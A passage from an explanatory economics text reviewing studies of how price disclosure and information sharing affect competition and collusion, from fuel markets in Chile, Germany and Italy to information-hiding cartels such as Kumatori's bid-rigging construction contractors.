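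The staged introduction is better evidence for the average effect than for this explanation, because areas with more searching differ in other ways and the app's records don't distinguish drivers from station managers checking on rivals. The regions joined in only four groups with usable data, which makes the statistical uncertainty hard to judge, and after July 2012 no stations remained outside the scheme for comparison. The average station gained an estimated $27,000 in 2013, while a driver who always used the cheapest nearby station instead of a random one would have saved only an estimated $8 to $38 a year.

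### When customers learn more than rivals

Germany introduced a similar scheme in 2013, and most studies find that prices or margins fell. In *Whom to Inform about Prices?*, Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2023) compared German stations with French ones and found that disclosure lowered petrol prices by about 2.7% and diesel prices by about 1.8%. In *Germany's Market Transparency Unit for Fuels*, Horvath studied 6,834 German stations and found that margins fell by 1–2 cents per litre.

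The German scheme gave stations little new information, because the large fuel companies already required their stations to check local rivals' prices several times a day. Drivers had no such system, so most of the new information went to them. In the example above, the share of drivers comparing prices would rise from 20% to 50%, but stations would notice a price cut no faster than before.

Montag and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing petrol and diesel, which the same stations sell. Diesel drivers cover almost twice the distance in a year, so they have more reason to look for low prices. Before the scheme, they were already sending about 64% more price reports per vehicle to a price-comparison app, so they should have learned less from disclosure. In the example, if the stations compete and a scheme informs a random 30% of drivers, the average price falls by 0.24 when 20% of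 drivers already compared prices and by 0.15 when half did. Petrol prices fell further than diesel prices, which fits this prediction. Prices also fell further where local radio stations began to broadcast the cheapest places to fill up.

The gap between the fuels was largest in the first five months, and the effect then settled at 1–2% for both. Drivers had reported the German prices from before the scheme to an app, and their reports might not have been representative, though official averages for other European countries gave similar results. But some comparisons between European countries over a longer period found that disclosure raised German prices. *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets* (Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter, 2025) found that disclosure had no notable effect in France and undid an earlier price reduction in Austria.

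Short studies could also miss collusion that takes time to develop. In Perth, Australia, petrol stations must tell the authorities their next day's prices each day. According to research that Luco cites, they took twelve years to learn to use this system to coordinate.

Signs on an Italian motorway favoured customers more than the German scheme did. *Price Uncertainty and Market Power in Retail Gasoline* studies these signs, which showed drivers the prices at the next four stations. Luco reports that margins fell by 20% after the signs were introduced.

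Making prices easier to compare doesn't always lower them. In April 2026, Germany limited fuel stations to one price increase a day, which cut the number of daily price cycles from eight to one. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* compares the two weeks before and after the change and finds that petrol margins rose by 5–6 cents per litre, with no significant effect on diesel. But the rule also restricted how often stations could raise prices, and energy costs were unusually high at the time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better information.

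### A retailer that lost its data

These schemes gave new information to everyone at once. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) studies a market in which one fuel retailer lost access to detailed, frequent data on its rivals' prices after an antitrust settlement, while the other retailers kept their access. Competition softened and margins rose.

Byrne and colleagues explain this as a form of commitment. Suppose two firms with no costs sell similar products, and each sells 12 − 2p + q units when it charges p and its rival charges q. If they choose prices at the same time, each charges 4 and earns 32. Now suppose only one firm can see and respond to the other's price. The uninformed firm can charge about 4.29, knowing that its rival's best reply is about 4.07. The uninformed firm then earns about 32.1 and the informed one about 33.2. Both gain,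 at their customers' expense, because the uninformed firm can't respond to a price cut, which commits it to its high price.

A regulator who restricts data to weaken collusion therefore has to consider who will still have it. The settlement didn't take the data away from every retailer, so it doesn't show what would have happened if all of them had lost it.

### Cartels that kept secrets from their own members

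Some cartels have chosen to limit what their members know about one another. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe how members of a graphite cartel passed round a calculator, and each secretly added its own sales to the total. Every firm could work out its own market share but not anyone else's. Cartels in plasterboard, copper plumbing tubes and polyethylene sent their figures to an intermediary, such as a trade group or a consulting firm, which returned only totals.

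These firms were already breaking the law, so they probably weren't hiding data to comply with it. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, detailed figures help a member choose where to cheat, which may be why the firms hid them. Several of the cartels also divided up markets, as the model assumes, but the statistical association between dividing markets and hiding data is weak. The firms might also have wanted to protect their business secrets in case the cartel collapsed. The cases show that colluders sometimes prefer less information, but not how much it raised their profits, because nobody observed the same cartels with full data.

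In *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner (2024) present better evidence of motive. They studied building contractors in Kumatori, Japan, who took turns winning the town's construction contracts. For each contract, the cartel chose a winner and told the other bidders to bid higher. In 2006 the town invited five of the contractors to bid for a public housing project about 17 times as large as their usual contracts, which made it unusually tempting to underbid the chosen winner.

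The organisers collected the project plans from the four intended losers to stop them from estimating the costs. On the day of the auction, an organiser showed each of them a slip of paper with a number above 700 million yen, but didn't reveal the winner's bid. The winner bid 630 million and the others between 705 and 723 million. A court later found that the organisers had left this gap to make the winning bid hard to guess.

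Suppose a project costs 80 to build, the town will pay at most 100, and a contractor who cheats by undercutting the cartel's chosen winner loses future contracts worth 12. If everyone knows the winner's bid, it can't exceed 92, because a cheat would gain more than 12 by undercutting a higher bid. As in Rotemberg and Saloner's booms, the cartel has to accept a lower price when the temptation to cheat is large. If the bid is secret, the winner can instead bid 100 with probability 0.6 and otherwise choose at random between 92 and 100. With the right probabilities for the bids below 100, a cheat can't expect to gain more than 12 from any bid.

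| Cheat's bid | Chance of winning | Profit from winning | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 92 | 100% | 12 | 12 |
| 96 | 75% | 16 | 12 |
| Just under 100 | 60% | 20 | 12 |

Secrecy raises the winner's average profit from 12 to about 18. The winner also has to follow the plan, but someone who has drawn a bid of 92 would rather bid just under 100. In the model, a mediator who knows the intended bid can report any deviation, and the winner would then lose future contracts too.

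The scheme works only if the town publishes all the bids afterwards, as Kumatori did. If it published only the winning bid, a contractor who bid 96 and lost would go undetected. The expected punishment would fall from 12 to 9, and cheating would be profitable. Kawai and colleagues prove that in this case secret bids add nothing to the profits of a cartel whose members take turns. A town could therefore make this kind of collusion harder by publishing only the winning bid.

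Their model predicts a large gap between the two lowest bids only for very large projects. In 63 auctions for this group of contractors, the gap was 11.4% of the town's maximum price for the housing project and averaged 0.93% for the other projects. They fitted the model to the data and calculated that the best winning bid for the housing project would have been about 545 million yen without secrecy. The actual bid of 630 million yen was within the range the model predicts with secrecy.

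Secret, random bids could raise the cartel's profits by about 56%, according to a model-based estimate that depends heavily on how often very large projects come up. The fitted distribution implies that about 5% of projects are large enough for an openly known bid to fall below the town's maximum price, but only one of the 63 projects was that large. A single large auction also can't show that the cartel chose its bid at random. The court record does establish that the organisers hid the bid to prevent cheating, which is rare direct evidence that colluders saw information as a threat to their agreement.

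The authorities caught all these cartels, and secrecy might have affected their chances of getting caught. Kawai and colleagues point out that a winning bid far below the others can look suspicious. Cartels that hide bids might therefore be over-represented in court records. But firms that share little data may find it easier to deny colluding. Wolitzky told MIT News that firms under investigation use this as a defence.

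### Uncertainty about costs and demand

Almost all of this evidence concerns what firms can see of each other's prices, bids and sales. Economists have also compared cartels' prices with the theories of Green and Porter and of Rotemberg and Saloner, in which demand matters. But how prices moved with demand doesn't show what the same firms would have done if they had known more or less about demand.

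*Price Leadership and Uncertainty about Future Costs* (Lemus and Luco, 2020) comes closer to testing the effect of uncertainty about the state. A Chilean policy limited how much wholesale fuel prices could change from week to week, which made stations' future costs more predictable. Retail margins fell, and they fell more in markets where some stations regularly led price changes, which Lemus and Luco treat as a sign of coordination. They conclude that less uncertainty about future costs made coordination harder. Better forecasts of demand had a similar effect on the two firms in the boom and slump example. But the Chilean policy also made costs steadier, so the fall in margins can't be attributed to information alone. To separate the effects of information and steadier costs, a government would have to publish better forecasts of wholesale prices without limiting the prices themselves.
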